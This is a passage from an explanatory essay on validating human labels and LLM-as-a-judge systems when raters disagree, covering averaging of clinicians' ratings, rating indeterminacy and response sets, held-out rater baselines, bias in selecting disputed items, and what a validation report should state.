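The best reply is that a compromise can be a legitimate rule for action even if it is nobody's opinion. Legislators, for example, often pass laws that none of them would have written alone. A clinic has to do something about each patient. If it leaves the decision to whichever of the ten clinicians is on duty, the patient has a 60% chance of a diagnosis. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) objects that letting the result depend on the assigned evaluator violates equal treatment. A common rule would treat patients with the same symptoms alike, and clinicians who would have preferred another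 rule may still have good reason to follow it.

This argument justifies having a common rule, but it doesn't justify every average. Jafari and colleagues point out that nobody explicitly chose the compromise that averaging creates, and that it may not correspond to any coherent approach to care. The average also depends on which psychiatrists are recruited. The reply's mean score is 3.33 with two psychiatrists like Rater A and one like Rater C, but 2.67 with one like A and two like C. If the pass mark is 3, whether the reply passes depends on who the third psychiatrist is.

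The psychiatrists could instead negotiate a rule, such as requiring a chatbot to identify itself as an AI once at the start of a conversation and to suggest professional help whenever there are signs of danger. A and C might both accept this as policy without changing their views of good care. Averaging their scores could not produce this rule, because the scores do not include their reasons.

Jafari and colleagues recommend checking reliability on each factor first and averaging the ratings only where reliability is adequate. For the other factors, they would ask experts to declare their clinical outlook before rating anything and keep the ratings for each outlook separate. This preserves information that averaging would lose, but a chatbot still has to send one reply, so someone must choose between the outlooks or find a compromise.

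### Correct, fair, useful and authorized

People often use "correct" for other qualities that a judgment may have or lack independently:

- Correct: the judgment meets a specified standard.
- Fair: its errors and burdens do not fall unjustifiably on some people more than others.
- Useful: it improves a decision that somebody has to make.
- Authorized: someone entitled to settle the matter for this purpose has adopted the standard.

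Suppose a clinic offers a longer interview to every patient with at least a 0.30 probability of depression. A and B both lead to an interview, so the difference of 0.56 nats between them has no practical effect on this patient. If the clinic raises the cutoff to 0.70, only A leads to an interview. Guerdan and colleagues call such a cutoff a policy determination. The clinic would still have to choose the cutoff even if it could forecast the clinicians' votes more accurately.

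A classifier can also apply DSM-5 correctly to 95% of patients and still be unfair if most of its mistakes affect people who speak through an interpreter. A standard itself can harm some people more than others. Jafari and colleagues suggest that strict rules about a chatbot's limits may reduce over-reliance on it but drive away people who have little other support. Looser rules may keep those people engaged but leave some of them confused about what the chatbot is.

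An authority that chooses a standard settles only some of the questions in dispute. For example, an insurance contract might cover therapy only after a DSM-5 diagnosis. If a clinician considers a widow depressed under one manual but not another, the contract can determine what the insurer owes her, but not whether she is ill or whether the contract is fair.

### Who may choose the standard

Developers often choose the standard implicitly, when they decide whom to recruit and how to combine the answers. Halpern's *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats this as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. Different methods of combining answers serve different normative aims. Mathematics can show how a method treats a minority's answers, but people must decide how much protection a minority should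 have.

Clinicians have a strong claim to judge which signs indicate depression and what usually happens to people who show them. They have a weaker claim to decide alone how many needless diagnoses are worth accepting to avoid missing one patient, because patients suffer much of the harm from both mistakes. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, caregivers and community health workers may judge a chatbot's behaviour by different standards than psychiatrists. They expect that including these groups would make agreement harder, but relying on psychiatrists alone would avoid that difficulty only by letting one group define the correct reply.

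Wallach and colleagues suggest that developers write down the definition separately from the technical procedure, so that people who cannot assess a scoring formula can still argue about what the definition includes. A former patient, for example, might usefully object that a definition of a "safe" reply ignores the harm of abruptly ending a conversation.

Wide participation does not guarantee a good standard. People can agree on a prejudice, and those most affected may be few or too ill to take part. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief for a set of guidelines can disregard minority views if marginalised people are left out of the process. Even if everyone affected could vote, the majority could still be wrong, so the process also needs protections such as published reasons and a way to appeal.

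The right to choose a standard also depends on what the system is for. A company may set rules for posts on its own platform, but that gives it no authority to define hate speech for a court. A crisis hotline can give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits people in immediate danger. Jafari and colleagues point out that a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed setting, since its next user may be in acute crisis or only curious about ways to cope with stress. They regard choosing a clinical approach during the conversation as an unsolved problem.

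## How to test an automated judge when raters disagree

A company may want an automated judge to apply its chosen standard to thousands of chatbot replies. The usual test counts how often each candidate judge matches the pooled human labels, and it can select the wrong judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what evaluators lose when people who find several answers reasonable have to pick one. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show that a common comparison between judges and human raters favours the judges.

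### Forced choices and response sets

Under forced choice, a rater must mark a comment either "toxic" or "not toxic". With response sets, the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable, which can be "toxic", "not toxic", or both. Guerdan and colleagues call it "rating indeterminacy" when an item can have more than one correct answer.

Suppose 100 people rate one comment. Of these, 40 accept only "toxic", 20 accept only "not toxic" and 40 accept both. When they have to choose, 90% of the people who accept both say "not toxic", perhaps because they are reluctant to accuse anyone. The share who say "toxic" is then

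0.40 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.44

and the majority label is "not toxic".

Judge X is a language model that evaluators ask about the same comment many times. It accepts the same answers as the people, in the same proportions, but it has the opposite habit and says "toxic" 90% of the time when it accepts both:

0.40 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.76

Its majority label is "toxic", so it gets the item wrong under the usual scoring, even though it interprets the comment exactly as the raters do. Judge Y never accepts both answers, but its forced choices happen to match the raters' perfectly.

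| | Raters | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 40% | 40% | 44% |
| Accept only "not toxic" | 20% | 20% | 56% |
| Accept both | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Say "toxic" when forced to choose | 44% | 76% | 44% |
| Majority label | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Accept "toxic", alone or with the other answer | 80% | 80% | 44% |
| Accept "not toxic", alone or with the other answer | 60% | 60% | 56% |

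Evaluators can pool these ratings in several ways. Hard pooling of the raters' forced choices gives "not toxic", and soft pooling gives the shares, 0.44 and 0.56. Soft pooling of response sets gives the share of raters who accept each answer, 0.80 and 0.60, which can add up to more than 1 because some raters accept both. A hard response set turns each share into a yes or no, so an item can have two correct answers.

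The pooling rule decides which judge wins. On forced choices, Judge Y has a KL divergence of 0 from the raters and Judge X has one of 0.23 nats. On response sets, Guerdan and colleagues use the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the judge's figures and the raters'. It is 0 for Judge X, and for Judge Y it is

((0.80 − 0.44)² + (0.60 − 0.56)²) / 2 ≈ 0.066

Suppose the company removes a comment if at least half of raters would consider "toxic" a reasonable label. The raters' response sets and Judge X's both lead to removal, while Judge Y's would leave the comment up. Judge Y would still be better for predicting how people will vote on a form with only two options.

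### Why forced choices do not reveal response sets

Guerdan and colleagues model a rating in three steps. A rater has a considered view of which answers are reasonable, may make a slip in reporting it, and then picks one answer from the set. In symbols,

O = F · E · θ

Here θ lists, for each response set, the share of raters who hold it as their considered view. E contains the probabilities of slips, F contains the probabilities that a rater with a given response set will choose each answer, and O lists the share of forced choices that evaluators observe for each answer.

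Evaluators who have only O cannot work backwards to θ, even if nobody makes a slip and they know the raters' habits. Suppose they know that people who accept both answers say "toxic" 10% of the time. All of these groups would still produce the same 44%:

| Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Say "toxic" | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 56 | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 44 | 80 |
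| 38 | 2 | 60 | 44 | 98 |

Most people reject the label "toxic" in the top row, while nearly everyone finds it reasonable in the bottom row. Recruiting more raters would make the 44% estimate more precise but would not help tell the rows apart.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, if raters make no slips, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task has an option for each possible set. The simplest fix is therefore to add a third option, such as "maybe", and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. An instruction to say "toxic" whenever that label is reasonable would also bring the raters and Judge X to the same figure, 80%, but it would hide how many people accept both answers.

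Many teams already have forced-choice data and cannot start again. They can ask for both kinds of rating on a small sample and estimate β, the probability that someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". In the example, 56 people chose "not toxic" and 36 of them accept both, so β is 36/56, or 0.64. The share who accept "toxic" is then

0.44 + 0.64 × 0.56 ≈ 0.80

For Judge X, β is 4/24, or 0.17, because it rarely chooses "not toxic" when it accepts both labels. Guerdan and colleagues report that about 100 ratings in both formats are enough for a reasonable reconstruction.

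A team that cannot collect even these can try different values of β. If the company's cutoff is 50%, the comment counts as toxic whenever β is above about 0.11. A conclusion that changes at such a low value is fragile, because it takes only about one in nine of the people who said "not toxic" also finding "toxic" reasonable.

### Eleven tasks and an assumption about people

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They put each question to each model ten times in both formats to measure how the models choose when several answers seem reasonable. The estimates of β varied widely between models, ranging from 0.10 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries.

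The researchers then compared ways of selecting a judge by how well the selected judge would do at two tasks. One was filtering, where a judge should remove the same outputs as the raters would. The other was estimating prevalence, the share of outputs that have some property. A judge can be good at one and bad at the other. If raters consider 100 of 1,000 replies toxic and a judge flags 100 entirely different ones, it estimates prevalence perfectly but misclassifies 200 replies.

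In the worst case, the standard method, which relies on forced choices, selected judges that performed 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper reported a 34% performance loss in a separate case study of toxicity, in which five models rated comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The final version includes toxicity among its 11 tasks.

The best judge often changed with the metric. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one form of the KL divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. In an example from Guerdan and colleagues' software, OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge but ranks fourth under forced choice. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same model did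 best on both Cohen's kappa and bias.

All these losses depend on an assumption about the human raters. The existing datasets recorded one answer per person, so nobody knows which other answers those people would have accepted. The researchers assumed a value of β for the raters, varied it across the range they had measured for the models, and kept it the same for every item in a task. The fluency result uses a β of 0, meaning nobody who called a summary "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent". The researchers therefore measured the differences between the models' habits but simulated the size of the resulting loss.

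The simulations do give some idea of when the problem is serious. Using metrics based only on the most common answer led to the selection of poor judges even when β was small. The best metric based on the full shares of forced choices did almost as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 or 0.3. For teams with only forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a metric of this kind, but they favour the KL divergence in a preprint of the paper and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of it, in the guide to their software.

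The model also assumes that everyone with the same response set chooses in the same way. Professional moderators might lean towards "toxic" when in doubt, and other people towards "not toxic". A single β would then be wrong for comments rated mostly by moderators.

Response sets also have drawbacks. A rater can avoid a hard decision on a yes-or-no question by marking both boxes, but a five-option scale has 31 possible response sets, and considering each option separately takes time. Raters may also mark options carelessly. Guerdan and colleagues find that errors in response sets leave the ranking of judges stable, because they affect the same human reference for every judge. The errors would still distort an estimate of how good the top-ranked judge is.

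### Why a judge can seem to agree better than people do

Evaluators often compare a judge's agreement with the pooled label to the raters' agreement with one another. If the judge's agreement is higher, they may conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as a person. He and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the judge, because pooling removes much of the noise from the label, while each human rater is compared with another individual, whose labels are noisier.

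The earlier example of raters who are independently right 80% of the time shows how large this effect can be. Two of them agree on 68% of yes-or-no items, and the majority vote of three is right on 89.6%. A judge that is right only 72.7% of the time matches that majority on

0.727 × 0.896 + 0.273 × 0.104 ≈ 0.68

of items. It seems to equal the raters, though it is clearly worse than any of them. If a fourth human rater took the same test, that person would match the majority on

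0.80 × 0.896 + 0.20 × 0.104 ≈ 0.74

of items, and the judge's shortfall would be visible.

He and colleagues make the comparison fairer in the same way. They hold out one rater, pool the ratings of the others by taking the median, and measure how well the held-out rater agrees with that median. They repeat this for every rater and combine the results into one Krippendorff's alpha. The judge's shortfall is

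matched gap = alpha for held-out raters − alpha for the judge

A positive gap means the human raters did better than the judge. The correction is not quite exact, because the judge is compared with the median of the whole panel, while each held-out rater is compared with the median of the other raters. It also works poorly with only three raters, because the median of the remaining two is almost as noisy as a single rating.

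They applied this method to three software benchmarks, each with the judge that had done best in the original study. GPT-4-turbo had rated 1,163 summaries of computer code, each of which three people had also rated. GPT-4 had rated 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code, and six people had rated each message for how well it says what changed and why. Mistral Large had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code, as had nine computer science students. All the figures below are alphas:

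| Criterion | Raters with one another | Judge with pooled label | Held-out rater with the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
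| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, the judge seems to beat the humans only when compared with the less fair baseline. The held-out rater is ahead in all nine rows, though by very little for the "why" of commit messages, and the gap for readability could be due to chance. He and colleagues also treated the judge as one more rater and compared it with each person separately, without pooling, which changed the nine gaps by at most 0.07.

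### A false lead on disputed items

Overall scores can hide how a judge does on the items that people dispute. When the six raters of commit messages rated what had changed, they were unanimous on only 8.5% of the messages, and their scores differed by two points or more on 45%. It makes sense to examine disputed items separately, but selecting them creates another bias.

Suppose three people rate items on a scale of 1 to 5, and each gives every item a 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. On some items they will give three different scores purely by chance. If evaluators set these items aside as "disputed" and compare each rater's score with the median of the other two, the average difference will be 1 point. For a fourth person who rates in the same random way, the average difference from the same medians would be only 0.78 points. The fourth person is no better than the others, but has an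 advantage because the evaluators selected items on which the original three happened to be far apart. An automated judge has the same advantage, since its scores, like the fourth person's, played no part in the selection.

This bias can explain GPT-4-turbo's large lead over human raters on disputed code summaries. On the summaries with the most disputed content, its alpha was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out raters' alphas were close to zero, giving it a lead of 0.43 in both languages. He and colleagues then put a human in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to select the disputed summaries. The human also led, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Since an ordinary rater can also appear superhuman on this test, GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence that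 it is superhuman.

The commit messages had enough raters for a better check. The researchers used three of the six raters to identify disputed messages and only the other three to score the judge and the held-out humans, then averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose the three. Before any correction, GPT-4 led the humans by 0.24 on messages with a disputed "why". Holding out a rater reduced the lead to 0.06, and separating the two groups of raters reduced it to 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared it with individual raters, but they had selected the messages for that comparison based on disagreement among the same six raters.

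Selecting unanimous items has the opposite effect. On summaries whose content all three people scored identically, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python. The humans' alpha was 1 by definition, because the selection kept only items on which they agreed. In the random example above, all three raters would sometimes give the same score by chance, and a fourth person would match it only a third of the time. Selection therefore also explains some of the judge's apparent failure on clear items, so comparing the judge with humans over all items is safer than using either subset alone.

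### Results for newer models

He and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They also tried two methods that combine several AI agents. In CodeVisionary the agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score, while SE-Jury merges the verdicts of several judging strategies. Both ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. These are the alphas with the pooled label for two of the benchmarks:

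| Judge | What changed | Why | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge in the original study | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| SE-Jury | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
| Held-out rater | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

No newer judge consistently beat the old ones. Across all nine criteria, including those for code summaries, each newer judge beat the original judge on at most four. CodeVisionary came close to the human baseline on the conciseness of summaries, but its alphas for fluency were only 0.02 for Java and 0.09 for Python.

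These figures are weak evidence that newer models are worse at judging code. The researchers reused prompts that others had written for older models, and different wording might have suited the new ones better. The raters are also a modest standard, because a model that correctly flagged a confusing variable name that nine students overlooked would score lower on agreement. Still, the results show that a developer cannot assume a more capable model will match a given panel's ratings more closely.

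The held-out baseline also does not solve the problem of forced choice. In the earlier toxic comment example, a randomly chosen rater matches the majority label "not toxic" 56% of the time, while Judge X matches it 24% of the time, despite having the same views. The held-out rater does better partly because people tend to resolve a forced choice in the same way, and the judge does not share that habit. Something similar may have happened with the software ratings, if people who hesitated between a 3 and a 4 tended to choose the lower score and the models the higher one. The datasets contain only single scores, so it is not possible to tell from them how much of the human lead arose this way.

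To rank many judges by one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. A judge scores 0 if it agrees with individual raters no better than random scoring would, and 1 if it agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. Items count more when raters agree closely. For the "why" of commit messages, the most disputed half of the items gets only 17% of the weight. This weighting makes sense if the disputes are mostly noise, but if they are principled, the score reflects little of how a judge performs on the items where the choice of judge matters most. The researchers recommend reporting the score together with separate results for each level of consensus.

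### Three cases from labels for AI behaviour

The same problems affect labels for AI behavior, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers who audited sycophancy labels in 2026 withdrew the kappa of 0.71 that they had reported earlier. On the common scale, 0.71 is "substantial" agreement, so a developer could have treated the labels as ground truth. Without a trustworthy measure of rater agreement, nobody can tell whether a judge that matches 80% of the labels is doing well. If evaluators publish every individual rating, others can recompute the agreement and correct it.

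For labels of whether a model gives way under pressure from a user, kappa is about 0.4 both between two humans and between a human and an automated judge. This is encouraging if the judge was compared with a single rater. If it was compared with a pooled label, the judge is probably worse than a person, as in the example where a judge with 73% accuracy seemed to equal raters with 80%. The judge may also make different mistakes from people even when the kappas are equal. People might miss cases at random, while the judge counts every polite apology as giving way. Replacing the people with the judge would then raise the measured rate of the behaviour, although agreement had stayed the same.

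In tests of customer-service agents, one ranking changed when the evaluators dropped the adjudicated labels, the ones that somebody had settled after the raters disagreed. It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose the raters agree on 160 conversations and an adjudicator settles another 40:

| | Correct on 160 agreed | Correct on 40 adjudicated | Correct on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System M | 140 (87.5%) | 20 (50%) | 160 (80%) |
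| System N | 136 (85%) | 28 (70%) | 164 (82%) |

Judge N scores higher on the full set, and judge M scores higher when the adjudicated labels are left out. If the adjudicator mostly corrected mistakes, such as a refund that a rater had overlooked, the full set is the better test. If the raters disagreed about how generous an agent should be to an angry customer, N's lead may only mean that its verdicts match the adjudicator's opinion.

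### What a validation report should state

A reader of a validation report needs enough information to judge whether the result would survive a different panel, pooling rule or use. The report should therefore state:

- **The use.** Say whether the judge will filter individual outputs, estimate how common something is or rank systems, and give any cutoff, who chose it and why.
- **The task.** Print the definition, the instructions and the options. Explain what raters had to do when several answers seemed reasonable, and whether the judge received the same instructions.
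- **The raters.** Describe who they were, how the evaluators recruited them and how many rated each item, and release the individual ratings where privacy allows.
- **The judge.** Give the exact model, the prompt, how many times the evaluators asked each question and how much the answers varied.
- **Response sets.** Report them, or the size of the sample with both kinds of rating. If β is an assumption, give the range of values over which the same judge stays best.
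- **The pooling rule and the metric.** Say whether another reasonable choice would have selected a different judge.
- **The human baseline.** Next to the judge's agreement with the pooled label, give a held-out rater's agreement with the rest of the panel, both with confidence intervals.
- **Disputed items.** Report clear and disputed items separately, with the number of each. Use different raters to select the items and to score the judge, or show how a human does in the judge's place.
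- **Adjudicated labels.** Count them, say who settled them and on what grounds, and give the ranking of systems with and without them.
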